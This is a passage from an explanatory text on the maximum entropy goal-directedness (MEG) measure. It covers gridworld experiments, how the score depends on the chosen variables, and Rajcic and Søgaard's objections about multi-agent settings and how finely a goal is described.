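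MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on the situations an observer samples, and suggest that interventions might separate true goals, which continue to predict behaviour when conditions change, from spurious ones. The score also depends on the choice of variables. If the utility can depend on which way the agent goes, the habit agent scores 0.11 with both arrangements, for the same reason that the designer could rewrite its habit as a preference for the feeling of moving left. In the extreme case, any deterministic system gets the maximum score for the goal of doing whatever it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat MEG as a measure of the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, and a low score as a lack of evidence rather than proof that there is no goal.

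Their experiments on a 4 × 10 grid with a cliff illustrate this. MEG fell towards zero as they made the agent's actions more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, even though the agent still acted optimally, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. When they used a neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest part of the target and a narrower goal predicted that behaviour better.

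The goal that best predicts an agent's behaviour under MEG can also differ from the one in its preference distribution. The earlier agent with preferences of 0.7 and 0.3 scores a matching lottery above getting the better outcome for certain, and with equal habits it chooses the lottery 59% of the time. If the observer considers only utilities over the two outcomes, a weak goal of getting the worse one best predicts this behaviour, with a MEG of 0.02. The behaviour is therefore slight evidence of a preference opposite to the one the designer specified. Calling C the agent's goal is safe only when the planner turns it into behaviour that favours the preferred outcomes.

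Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that no such measure can be objective. Some of their examples are weak objections to MEG. For example, if there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse looking for it may be indistinguishable from one wandering at random. MEG gives both a score of zero, which is correct for a measure of evidence. They also note that the formalism behind MEG models a single agent and assumes that other agents' decisions don't affect its utility. If two mice compete for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable.

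Their more serious objection is about how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese or just something to eat, and it may want it now or be content to wait. An observer can test some of these descriptions by replacing the cheese with other food or delaying the meal, just as swapping the rooms separated the preference agent from the habit agent. Each test rules out some descriptions, but those that differ only in situations nobody has tried will still fit the observed behavior equally well.
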